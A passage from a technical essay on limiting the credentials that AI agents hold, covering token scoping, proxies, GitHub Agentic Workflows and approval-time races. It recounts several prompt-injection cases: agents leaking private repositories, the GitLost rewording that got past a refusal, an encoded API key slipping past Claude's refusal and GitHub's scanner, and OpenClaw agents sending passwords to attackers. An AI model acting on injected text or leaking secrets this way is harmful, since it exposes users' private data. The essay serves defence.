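| Token for all issues in the organisation | 400,000 | 399,999 | 395,000 |

(The last column assumes that the other 199 repositories are private.)

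If `widgets` is public, a token limited to its issues exposes nothing new, but an organisation-wide token exposes 395,000 private issues to anyone who can post a public issue.

In Syed and Yasaei's experiment, attacks in fetched text succeeded about a third as often as attacks in pasted text. For the public repository with the narrow token, fetching simply reduces the risk. For the private one, it also means fewer successful attacks, but each one can reach 4,999 issues that the inline bot could not read. A bot that can only choose among three labels reveals very little of their content per run, while a bot that writes comments can reveal whole issues.

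Broad read access is much more dangerous for a private mailbox than for a public repository. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has to answer one email in a mailbox of 60,000. The stranger who sent that email has seen only that one, so read access to the whole mailbox could expose 59,999 more to them. If 100 more arrive each day and the access lasts 30 days, it also covers 3,000 messages that did not exist when the user approved it. Some of those may contain password-reset links that the attacker requested, so read access to a mailbox can give an attacker control of the user's other accounts.

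### Six limits on a credential

A credential can be narrow in some respects and broad in others. The settings in the last column would suit the bot that labels issue 4127.

| Dimension | What it limits | A narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Which data the credential opens | Issue 4127 |
| Operation | What its holder can do with the data | Read |
| Duration | How long it works | Two minutes |
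| Number of uses | How many requests it covers | One |
| Intended recipient (the "audience" in OAuth) | Which service should accept it | The issue service |
| Binding to a holder | Who can use it | A program that has a particular private key |

The last two limits mainly help against theft of the credential. A hijacked agent is still the credential's legitimate holder and can send its requests to the right service, so stopping it depends on the limits on resource and operation.

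Limiting the number of uses can be effective because injected text has no effect until the model reads it, and by then a single-use credential no longer works, even if it could have opened any issue in the repository. Few services offer single-use credentials for reading, and one use is not enough for an agent that also needs the comments or has to retry after a network error. But a harness can get much the same protection by fetching everything the task needs and revoking the token before showing the model the result.

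### The user, the agent and the task

An agent that acts for a user should have only rights that the user has (U), the organisation allows the agent (A) and the task needs (T), so its rights should fall within U ∩ A ∩ T. If a developer can read 40 repositories, the company allows the agent into 10, and the task concerns one that is in both groups, the agent should be able to read only that one.

Leaving out any of the three causes a different problem. Without U, a junior employee can use the agent to read files they cannot open themselves, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Without A, the agent can enter any system the user can, including those the company wants to keep it out of, such as payroll. Without T, one injection exposes everything the user and the agent may both read.

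Real products often enforce only part of this. GitLab (2026) announced in November that people can start its agents from a Slack conversation, and that each request runs with the requester's own GitLab permissions. This enforces U, but a senior engineer's permissions may cover hundreds of projects when the task needs only one or two. GitLab's scheduled automations have no requester, so each runs under its own service account, and its safety depends on how narrowly someone has scoped that account's permissions.

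The harness also has to fix T before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the agent can request more access partway through a task, a hijacked agent can request it too.

### The finest scope that GitHub and Gmail offer

GitHub is fairly good at limiting operations and less good at limiting resources. According to OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, each workflow run automatically gets a short-lived token for its own repository, with specific permissions. The operator can reduce these in the workflow file:

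```
permissions:
  issues: read
```

This token can read issues and their comments but cannot change them, and it cannot read a private repository's code. For access to other repositories, an operator can register a GitHub App and have it create tokens that last an hour and cover only chosen repositories and permissions. A personal access token, which a user creates by hand, can have similar limits. None of these tokens can be limited to issue 4127, because GitHub cannot restrict access to issues more narrowly than a whole repository.

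Many people do not get even that far, because a broad token is convenient. Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes the easy way, which is to put a token in an environment variable and tell the agent it can use GitHub's command-line program.

Gmail's ordinary read-only permission covers the whole mailbox. A narrower one covers the headers and labels of every message but not the bodies, which an agent usually needs. No permission is limited to one sender or one label. Add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail, can get temporary access to the single message the user has open. That suits a button that summarises the current email, but an agent that works through the inbox overnight cannot use it.

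Operators can create the missing scope themselves. A mail rule can forward support requests to a separate mailbox, which is the only one the agent's credential opens. For GitHub, the harness can provide a `get_issue` tool that takes no arguments and always returns issue 4127. The token behind the tool still opens the whole repository, so this only works if the agent cannot get hold of the token itself. Anthropic's wrapper for its triage bot used the same idea less strictly, fixing the repository but not the issue.

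With a tool this narrow, the harness could paste the issue text itself, since it already knows the number. The exposure would be the same, with less machinery. Using the tool still means that the text arrives as a tool result and that a long document isn't loaded unless the agent needs it. References are most useful when the agent has to choose what to read, for example to find duplicates of a new bug report. But that task requires access to thousands of issues, so a credential sufficient for it can't be narrow.

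### Narrowing a token for one run

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use someone's account without their password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, traditionally limited by a list of scopes such as `issues:read`. Two extensions help with agents.

With OAuth token exchange, standardised in 2020, a harness can exchange a broad token for a narrower one before each run. It sends the authorization server the user's token and, optionally, one that identifies the agent, along with the service and scopes it wants. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, so the receiving service can apply the limits on each. The authorization server's policy determines what the new token allows. The standard doesn't restrict the token to permissions that the user and agent share, so a poorly written policy can return one as broad as the original.

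Ordinary scopes are also too crude for single objects, since the service would need a separate scope for every issue. Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, replace the list of words with structured data:

```
{ "type": "issue",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "widgets/4127" }
```

The extension provides a format for such a request, but a service has to define the types it accepts and check every call against them. An operator can do that for its own systems but cannot use the format to get a single-issue token from GitHub.

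Both extensions require a request to the authorization server for each narrower token. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service creates the first code from a secret root key, and each added restriction uses the previous code as its key:

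```
s0 = HMAC(root_key, token_id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "issue = widgets/4127")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:05")
```

The harness might start with a macaroon that has the code `s1` and can read every issue. It adds the last two restrictions and gives the agent the token's ID, all three restrictions and `s3`. The service has the root key, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with `s3` and check that the request satisfies every restriction. The agent can add restrictions, for instance before passing the token to another agent, but it can't remove the existing ones. To remove the time limit, for example, it would need `s2`, which it can't work out from `s3`.

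The harness must keep the broader macaroon out of the agent's reach, or the agent could use it to bypass the restrictions. The service must also be able to check each restriction and reject any it does not recognise. GitHub and Gmail do not accept macaroons, so an operator who wants to use them with those services has to run a gateway that checks the macaroon and then makes the request with an ordinary token.

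### Filtering search results by permission

Many agents search a company's documents instead of fetching one by name. The search index usually contains a copy of every document, so a credential for the index gives about the broadest access possible. The software can compensate by storing a list of permitted readers with each document and removing from each query's results any document the requesting user may not open. It has to do this before the model reads the results, because a model can leak any document it has read, even if it is instructed not to.

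Filtering search results by the user's permissions limits the agent to what the user may read, not to what the task needs. An injection in one document can still get the agent to search for anything else the user may read. The stored permissions can also be out of date. If the index copies them every night, someone who loses access to a document in the morning can still find it through the agent that afternoon.

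### Filtering by author

GitHub's Agentic Workflows can also filter content by who wrote it. The product lets teams describe a workflow in plain English and have an agent run it on GitHub Actions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that each item gets a trust level based on its author's relationship to the repository and whether a maintainer has vetted it. The operator sets a minimum level, and a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes everything below it before the result reaches the model.

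| Minimum level | What the agent can see |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | The above, plus content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | The above, plus content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything except content from blocked users |

Text that never reaches the model cannot hijack it, so this protection does not depend on how well the model resists injection, but it does depend on the maintainers. GitHub Next notes that comments from a maintainer's stolen account would still count as approved. An injection that a maintainer merges without noticing would get the highest level. In private repositories, there is no filter by default, and every item counts as approved, whoever wrote the words in it.

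The filter works poorly for triage bots, which need it most. By default, GitHub sets the minimum to `approved` for public repositories, so a triage agent cannot fetch a newcomer's issue. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for community triage, but it counts people as contributors only if they have contributed code, so someone who has reported ten bugs without writing a patch stays at the lowest level. Most users of a popular program are in that position, and sorting their reports is the main reason to have a triage bot.

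The operator can lower the minimum to `none`, which gives up nearly all of the protection. GitHub recommends this level for jobs such as spam detection, and only if the agent's output is reviewed before it takes effect. Alternatively, a maintainer can raise a particular issue to `approved` by adding a label, or a thumbs-up if the operator has turned that feature on. The maintainer then has to read every newcomer's issue before the bot can, which is much of the work the bot was supposed to save. Manual approval makes more sense for a later, riskier step, such as having an agent write a fix once a person has accepted the bug report.

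A separate setting, `allowed-repos`, limits which repositories the agent can read through the gateway. It can only narrow what the token allows. By default, it allows every repository the token can reach, so it doesn't restrict a broad token unless the operator changes it.

### The 2025 attack through GitHub's MCP server

Two demonstrations tested an agent that could read both public issues and private repositories. The first, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), provided the GitHub example in Willison's lethal trifecta. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a test account through GitHub's MCP server and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained an injection that led Claude to read the account's private repositories and copy what it found into a public pull request, including the names of private projects,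 the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow a tool and stop watching what it does. Invariant Labs attributes the problem to the design of the whole agent system. It says that the server's code worked as intended and that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server.

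Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, proposes limiting each session to one repository. Once the agent has used a tool on one repository, the software blocks calls that name another, so the user's token can stay broad. In the demonstration, the user's request would have tied the session to the public repository before Claude read the malicious issue. The published rule compares the repository named in each call, so a tool that searches across repositories would need its own rule. The rule also cannot protect one private issue from another in the same repository.

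### GitLost

The second demonstration, in July 2026, used GitHub's Agentic Workflows, then in preview. *GitLost*, Levi's report for the company Noma Security, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a public comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

The malicious issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It contained some routine questions and a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched that file and posted it in a public comment. Both repositories belonged to Noma, and the file contained only a line of test text.

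The system refused at first, but Levi tried variations until adding one ordinary linking word before the request made it comply. It is unclear which defence failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) credits GitHub Copilot's built-in guardrails for the earlier refusals. mcp.directory's *GitLost* quotes workflow settings that name Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and attributes the failure to a separate job that scans the agent's output. Levi gives no success rate.

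Levi also writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, which is true if the organisation assigns new issues automatically. A stranger cannot assign an issue in someone else's repository, and according to mcp.directory the researchers assigned this one themselves. Levi reports that other triggers also worked.

#### The flaw and the configuration

The model's flaw was treating a stranger's question as part of its task, but the configuration determined what the answer could contain. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that these agents cannot read other repositories by default. An operator has to create a personal access token that covers them and add it to the workflow. With the default token, the same injection could only have made the agent quote a file that was already public.

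mcp.directory quotes several developers who made this argument in comments on Noma's test issue. They said GitHub was not at fault because Noma had given an agent a token for private repositories and then let the public question the agent. They are right that this setup made the attack damaging. A stranger who opens an issue is in effect the agent's user and has no right to read private repositories, so the intersection rule would have excluded the file.

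Still, the configuration was understandable, since GitHub supports workflows that read several repositories, and one broad token is less work than many narrow ones. The setup also had other, stricter limits. According to mcp.directory, the agent's GitHub tools were read-only, and it could write only a comment. Both restrictions held, but the file still got out because nothing compared the text's source with its destination.

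SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma recommends organisations treat all text from users as untrusted, clean it before the agent reads it, give agents the minimum permissions, and restrict what they can post in public. In this case, either limiting the token to the public repository or setting `allowed-repos` to that repository would have been enough.

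#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. In July, mcp.directory reported that the remedy under discussion was a documentation change, and that GitHub had neither released a code fix nor answered a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* added that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw.

GitHub's descriptions of the product are not quite consistent. On the page introducing it, GitHub promises six layers of security that prevent agents from leaking private data. GitHub Next is more careful and states that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The software already labels data from private repositories but does not yet block that data from reaching an unauthorised destination.

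The secrecy rules that GitHub Next plans to enforce, which resemble the confidentiality labels in FIDES, would have stopped GitLost. An agent may read from a private repository only if it already has that repository's secrecy tag, and it may write only to places that have every secrecy tag the agent has. Noma's agent could not have read the file without the private repository's tag, and if it had the tag, it could not have posted the comment, because a public issue has no secrecy tags. Neither check depends on the injection's wording or how broad the token was.

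GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, cites release coverage mentioning enclaves, a form of isolation meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. The agent's permissions are still read-only by default. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions an operator grants directly, so they depend on how each team configures its workflow.

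## Where the credential is kept

In Levi's GitLost demonstration, the agent read a private file with a token its operator had supplied for reading such files, then posted the text publicly. Nobody stole a credential. Cline's attacker, however, had a copy of the npm token, which still worked more than a week after Cline removed the bot.

An attacker can steal a credential by copying it, then use it from another machine. An attacker who hijacks the agent can also misuse the credential in place: the agent sends harmful requests with it, and the attacker never sees it. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach prevents theft, but the risk of misuse still depends on what the credential allows and which requests the agent can make.

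Developers use SSH keys to log in to servers and sign code changes. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's sandboxes for coding agents leave the private key on the user's machine and let programs in the sandbox request signatures. A hijacked agent cannot copy the key, but it can get a malicious change signed for as long as it can send these requests.

A stolen credential also works outside every limit the operator has put on the agent's tools and network, and an attacker can use it within minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and began copying data from the victim's Azure key store, all within five minutes. Few operators could notice a leak and revoke the credential in that time.

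An operator has four main places to keep a credential:

| Place | Can a hijacked agent copy the credential? | What can it do without copying it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | Yes, by writing it into any output | Anything the credential allows, if the agent has a tool that can send the request |
| The agent's process or files | Usually, if it has a shell or can read files | Anything the credential allows, within the limits of its tools |
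| A tool server | No, if the server is isolated from the agent | Call any tool the server offers, with any arguments the server accepts |
| A credential proxy outside the sandbox | No, unless a service repeats the credential in a response | Send any request to which the proxy will add the credential |

### Credentials that the agent can read

A credential enters the context when someone pastes a key into a chat or a developer writes one into the system prompt. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out that it may then be copied into conversation histories, logs and memory stores, all of which exist to retain text.

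A credential can also reach the model by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the credential leaks they found. A developer has a program print a token to check that it works, and the harness passes all the program's output to the model.

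According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks tell developers to keep keys in environment variables. However, an agent with a shell can often print those variables.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that plaintext secrets were one of four recurring failures its red team, which attacks systems to test them, found in six months of testing agents. It lists tokens in Git repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables. Blocking outbound connections slowed the testers down, but they could often still get secrets by gradually leading the agent to reveal them in the chat. A firewall does not cover the agent's ordinary replies, which for a triage bot are public comments. NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how often the attacks worked.

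Developers can expose these files without any attack. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the whole command, including any password, in a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The secrets came from about 2% of the repositories with such a file.

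#### Okta's tests

Okta, which sells identity and access products, tested what agents do with credentials they can read. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe several experiments with OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on users' machines:

- An agent using dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions, had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put its entire credential store in the email field, including passwords and a GitHub token, though nobody had asked for them.
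- An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a help-desk administrator. The user had earlier given it permanent access to some stored passwords, and it sent a Wi-Fi password to an attacker over Telegram.
- An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to the whole computer, and the attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent would show a login token only on the computer's own screen. After a restart erased its context, it sent the attacker a screenshot that contained the token.

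In another test, an agent disclosed a Gmail token and then immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

The tests show that such disclosures can happen but don't measure how often. Kirk and Daly report no success rates, and IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* quotes the team saying it "just started playing around with OpenClaw". The most dramatic result came from a weak model that few companies would choose. In the Sonnet 4.6 test, the attacker gave orders through the owner's own account, which is a different problem from an instruction in a fetched document. Some Claude agents also refused, and one became so cautious that it would not answer harmless questions about how it stored a token.

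Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. These instructions came from the user, and the rate for instructions in fetched text might be much lower, but a model's caution is poor protection for a file it can open.

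### Microsoft's finding on the Claude Code action

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic left the API key in Claude Code's main process but removed it from the programs that Claude Code launches. In workflows that strangers can start, the shell tool therefore runs commands in an environment scrubbed of credentials.

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that Claude Code's file-reading tool lacked the same protection. The tool ran inside the main process, which still had the Anthropic API key, so it could open the file listing that process's environment variables. In a lab test, an injection got Claude to read this file and reveal the key. The injection requested the key in a slightly altered form, which got it past both Claude's tendency to refuse to print secrets and GitHub's secret scanner.

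Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to sensitive files of this kind. The fix leaves the key where it was, so every other tool in the same process needs an equivalent restriction. Such gaps are easy to miss. A frontier model tested the running system for an hour and found nothing useful, and the researchers found the flaw only after they gave the model the code.

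GitHub's Copilot agent had a similar weakness. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the security researcher Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that Copilot removed secrets from the shell's environment but left them in the parent process, where shell commands could read them. The agent leaked four credentials in an ordinary Git push, which the firewall allowed. The secret scanner missed them because they were encoded.

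### Tool servers and credential proxies

A tool server makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf. When the agent calls `get_issue`, the server adds the token, contacts GitHub and returns the issue. In the demonstration by Invariant Labs, the attacker needed only the GitHub server's ordinary tools to expose private repositories, so hiding the token from the agent would not have prevented the attack.

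The server also has to be isolated from the agent. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, an ordinary GitHub Actions machine stores the keys for MCP servers in variables and files that every process can see. An agent with a shell could bypass the tools and read the keys directly.

A credential proxy does the same job for network requests in general. In Docker's sandboxes, it works like this:

1. The user stores the real key on the host machine, and the sandbox gets a placeholder.
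2. A program in the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder.
3. The proxy on the host checks whether it has a credential for that destination.
4. If it does, it puts the real key in the request and forwards it.

With a proxy, existing programs can work without a special tool for each service, but the proxy has to change requests that HTTPS normally encrypts all the way to the destination. Anthropic's deployment guide explains that the proxy must decrypt and re-encrypt each request, which requires installing a certificate in the sandbox so that programs trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and need extra network rules. A tool server avoids these problems because it makes its own requests, but someone has to write the tools.

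Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a credential vault, tested its proxy with 16 checks in September 2026, and it passed them all. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers could not find the credential in the code's environment variables, its copy of the request or the usual credential files. Three outside services that send back whatever they receive did not get the credential either. The checks did not cover redirects or a compromised destination.

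Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the vault. The rating for sending the credential to the wrong destination fell from 20 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own judgements, but the pattern makes sense because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a proxy adds the token to the request.

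### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates credentials

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines tool servers, a proxy and delayed writes. GitHub designed it assuming that the agent will try to read, change and send things it should not.

| Component | Credentials | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | None, by design | Runs the agent and its shell commands |
| MCP gateway | The tools' credentials, which no other component has | Starts the tool servers and passes the agent's calls to them |
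| API proxy | The key for the model | Forwards requests to the model's provider |
| Network firewall | None | Blocks connections to domains that are not on a list |
| Detection job | No write permission | Has another model check the proposed changes |
| Output job | Write permission for the operations it performs | Applies changes that pass the checks |

A bot that labels issue 4127 would read it through the gateway. When the bot requests a label, a component called Safe Outputs checks that the request has the right format and records it in a file, without contacting GitHub. Nothing on GitHub changes while the agent runs.

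Once the agent stops, the file goes to the detection job, where a model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the model finds a problem, the workflow ends without applying any changes. Otherwise the output job checks that each operation is one the operator permitted and that there are not too many of them. It also cleans the text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites, and then applies the label.

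The output job also controls which issue gets the label. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) makes the issue that started the workflow the default target. The agent can choose another only if the operator sets the target to `"*"`. With the default setting, a hijacked labelling bot started by issue 4127 could mislabel that issue but no others.

According to the specification, an agent can still write plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. Staged writes alone also do not stop a leak, since GitLost needed only one permitted comment.

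GitHub's documents differ slightly on whether the agent container holds any credentials. *Under the hood* describes an agent with no access to secrets, but the specification forbids only write credentials and allows the agent a read-only token. Such a token is almost useless to a thief if the repository is public, but if it is private, the thief can read the code until the token expires. An operator should therefore check which credentials the container holds.

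GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the model proxy does not distinguish between callers inside the agent container. Any program there may be able to send requests to the model. An attacker who gets code running in the container cannot take the key but may still run up the operator's bill.

### What the isolation costs

GitHub says agents without secrets face a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, package managers and other programs already installed on the machine, so many stop working in a plain container. Reinstalling these programs inside the container would duplicate the setup and require the firewall to allow more destinations.

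As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent use the host machine's programs through a restricted view of the host's file system. Most of that view is read-only, and empty folders cover selected paths to hide their contents. According to the firewall's documentation, the home directory stays writable in this mode. Programs often save credentials there, so on a machine that a company maintains itself, the protection may depend on whether someone remembered to hide the right paths.

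The firewall and the text filters also remove useful information. Before the agent reads an issue's text, the software replaces links to unapproved domains with "(redacted)". If a user reports a crash and links to a log on an unapproved domain, the agent cannot see the address. The operator can approve the domain, but then the agent can also send data there.

Delaying the writes makes some tasks awkward. An agent that creates an issue does not learn its number during the run, so GitHub provides temporary identifiers that the output job replaces later. An agent that has to open a pull request, wait for GitHub's tests and correct the code would need another run. The detection job adds a model call to each run, and a false alarm blocks all the changes.

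These costs are easiest to accept for a labelling bot, which needs no compiler and makes one small change at the end.

### How a credential proxy fails

If a proxy adds a credential to every request, whoever controls the agent can act with the proxy's authority. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls this a confused deputy in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. The compiler in Hardy's story had the same flaw.

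A list of permitted domains is only a partial remedy. If the proxy adds a token to any request for `api.github.com`, a hijacked agent can reach every repository and operation that the token covers. To let the agent read issue 4127 and nothing else, the proxy has to check each request's type and full path.

An attacker can also use a permitted domain with their own credential. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine that has to reach Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's API key and get it to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's domain was on its list of permitted domains. No one stole or misused the user's credential. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine. The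 company now describes each permitted domain as a "capability grant".

A credential shared among agents must cover everything that any of them needs. If one agent needs the `widgets` repository and another needs the payroll repository, an attacker who hijacks either agent may be able to reach both. Docker makes stored service secrets available to every sandbox by default, though users can limit a secret to one sandbox. Thakker adds that a shared credential makes all the agents look the same in the service's logs.

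Even with a proxy, an agent may be able to reach the secret through its shell if the vault is on the same machine. A service can also return the credential, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy masks copies of custom secrets that it recognises in responses, but Docker warns that this cannot catch every form of a secret.

### When a proxy is useful

Thakker recommends that a proxy check which agent is calling, permit only listed destinations, and get a short-lived credential limited to that call. For issue 4127 in a company's private repository, the rule might be:

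```
Caller:     labelling bot, run 58
Request:    GET api.github.com/repos/acme/widgets/issues/4127
Credential: read issues in widgets; revoke after this call
```

The harness gives run 58 its own identity when the run starts, so the proxy can reject the same request from another agent. The request line has to come from the trusted event that started the run, not from anything the agent writes. The proxy limits the run to one issue, but the token it uses covers all the repository's issues and lasts as short a time as possible.

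Some products meet only part of this description. 1Password's Credential Broker, which entered public preview for GitHub Actions in July 2026, checks a workflow's identity and gives each run its own credential, according to Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities* (2026). These credentials replace keys that would otherwise stay in the workflow's configuration for months. But the broker delivers the credential to the run, so an agent that can read the run's environment may still leak it. Thakker suggests tying such a token to the machine or container that requested it, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. The operator should also check that the agent cannot reach a refresh token, since a thief could use one to keep getting new short-lived tokens.

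## Content that changes between approval and reading

Even if a proxy lets run 58 read only issue 4127, someone can edit the issue's text after approval and before the agent reads it, and the issue number stays the same. Pasted text avoids this problem if the harness takes it from the event that started the run.

### The race

Suppose a maintainer has to approve each stranger's issue, by adding a label, before the triage bot reads it:

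```
10:00:00  The maintainer reads issue 4127 and finds it harmless
10:00:05  The maintainer adds the label, which starts a run
10:00:20  The issue's author edits the text
10:00:40  The agent fetches issue 4127 and reads the edited text
```

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The maintainer approves the issue at 10:00:00, but the author edits it before the agent reads it at 10:00:40, so the agent never sees the approved text. The author doesn't need a stolen token, as RyotaK's attacker did, because GitHub lets people edit their own issues. The race matters only if the agent waits for approval before reading. If it reads every new issue without approval, a stranger can include the injection from the start.

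The problem is much older than agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the classic case, in which a privileged program checks the file at some path and then opens the same path. Because a path is only a name, an attacker can make it lead to a different file between the check and the open. The usual fix is to get a stable reference to the file itself and use it for everything that follows.

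Their definition of the race has two conditions. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the world at the check, *s*<sub>u</sub> the state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) whatever action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action is vulnerable if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

If someone adds a thumbs-up to issue 4127, the issue's state changes, but fetching the text returns the same words. If the author edits the text, the state changes and fetching the text returns different words.

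Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that all of them could act on a page that had changed since they read it. A model can take several seconds to choose its next click, and the page may change in that time. An agent might decide to buy something because the price is below the user's limit, then click after the price has risen. This can happen without prompt injection, so a model that resists every injection is still exposed. Their defence monitors the page while the model is deciding and cancels the action if something relevant has changed, leaving a gap of around a tenth of a second in which a change could go undetected.

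*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for the race in 66 of AgentDojo's tasks and judged that in 56 of them, one step reads something and a later step assumes it has not changed. These are opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. The paper's most effective defence combined the two tool calls into one operation, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the users' requests only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.

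Combining calls does not help when the check is a person's approval, because the run can only start after that approval. The gap then includes any time the run spends in a queue. Operators have little research to guide them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only these two papers on the race.

### Repeated fixes in Claude Code Action

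The security researcher John Stawinski found a race of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action in 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic has fixed the problem for one kind of text at a time. On 29 August, Anthropic (2025) added a filter that leaves out comments and reviews created or edited after the trigger, but it did not cover titles. Another change, recorded in Anthropic's *Claude Code Action*, puts the title from the original event in the prompt instead of one fetched later. After RyotaK's report, the action also began to ignore issues edited after the trigger.

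A filter like this has to know when the trigger occurred. In August 2026, Jha, of the code-review company CodeAnt AI, reported that the action could get the time wrong when a label started the run. Version 1.0.185 made two decisions, using different events:

- To decide whether the run could start, it checked the permissions of the person behind the event that GitHub had sent.
- To decide which comments to include, it searched the issue's history for the newest event with the same label and used that event's time as the cutoff, whoever had caused it.

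The cutoff was meant to protect the agent from references whose content changes, but it was set by the newest event with this label, which could also change after approval. GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change code. Someone with this role could not start a run, but their later label event could set the cutoff for a run that a maintainer had started, so comments written after the maintainer's approval entered the prompt.

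CodeAnt tested five cases. In those where a run started, the maintainer approved it at 10:01 and the collaborator posted a comment at 10:02.

| Case | Permission check | Cutoff | The 10:02 comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collaborator tries to start the run | Failed | None | Not reached | Nothing written |
| Only the maintainer's label event exists | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |
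| A later event has a different label | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |
| A later event by the collaborator has the same label | Passed | 10:03 | Included | File committed and pushed |
| The same, but the code requires both events to come from the same person | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |

The results were the same in three repetitions. The maintainer's task was to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The comment supplied a value and contained no instructions. The test used a local stand-in for the model, so it shows what the action let through, not how Claude would respond. But the attack only requires the model to do what the maintainer asked, so better resistance to injection would not prevent it.

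Requiring the same person was enough in this test, but Jha warns that it does not fully identify an event. For example, a maintainer might add the same label twice. GitHub's *Issue event types* lists a unique ID, a time and the person responsible for every event. Jha recommends using one event's identity for both decisions and stopping the run if more than one event could be the right one.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August and rated it high severity, at 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Jha explains that it was not critical because an attack required a workflow started by a label, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing and a task whose output depended on the added text. As of 24 August, no fixed version had been confirmed, and none seems to have been announced since. Until there is one, operators can restrict the trigger label to people with write access and have someone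 review the output of these runs before other software uses it.

In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood groups the flaw with two others that CodeAnt found in developer tools. In all three, a check was correct when it ran, but the software later read something that had changed since.

### Four remedies

An operator can keep the approved text, refer to a version that cannot change, detect a change, or leave out whatever has changed.

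| Remedy | What the agent gets after an edit | Cost in freshness | Cost in storage | References that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the text at approval | The approved text | Misses later corrections | A full copy for each run | Any that the harness can read at approval |
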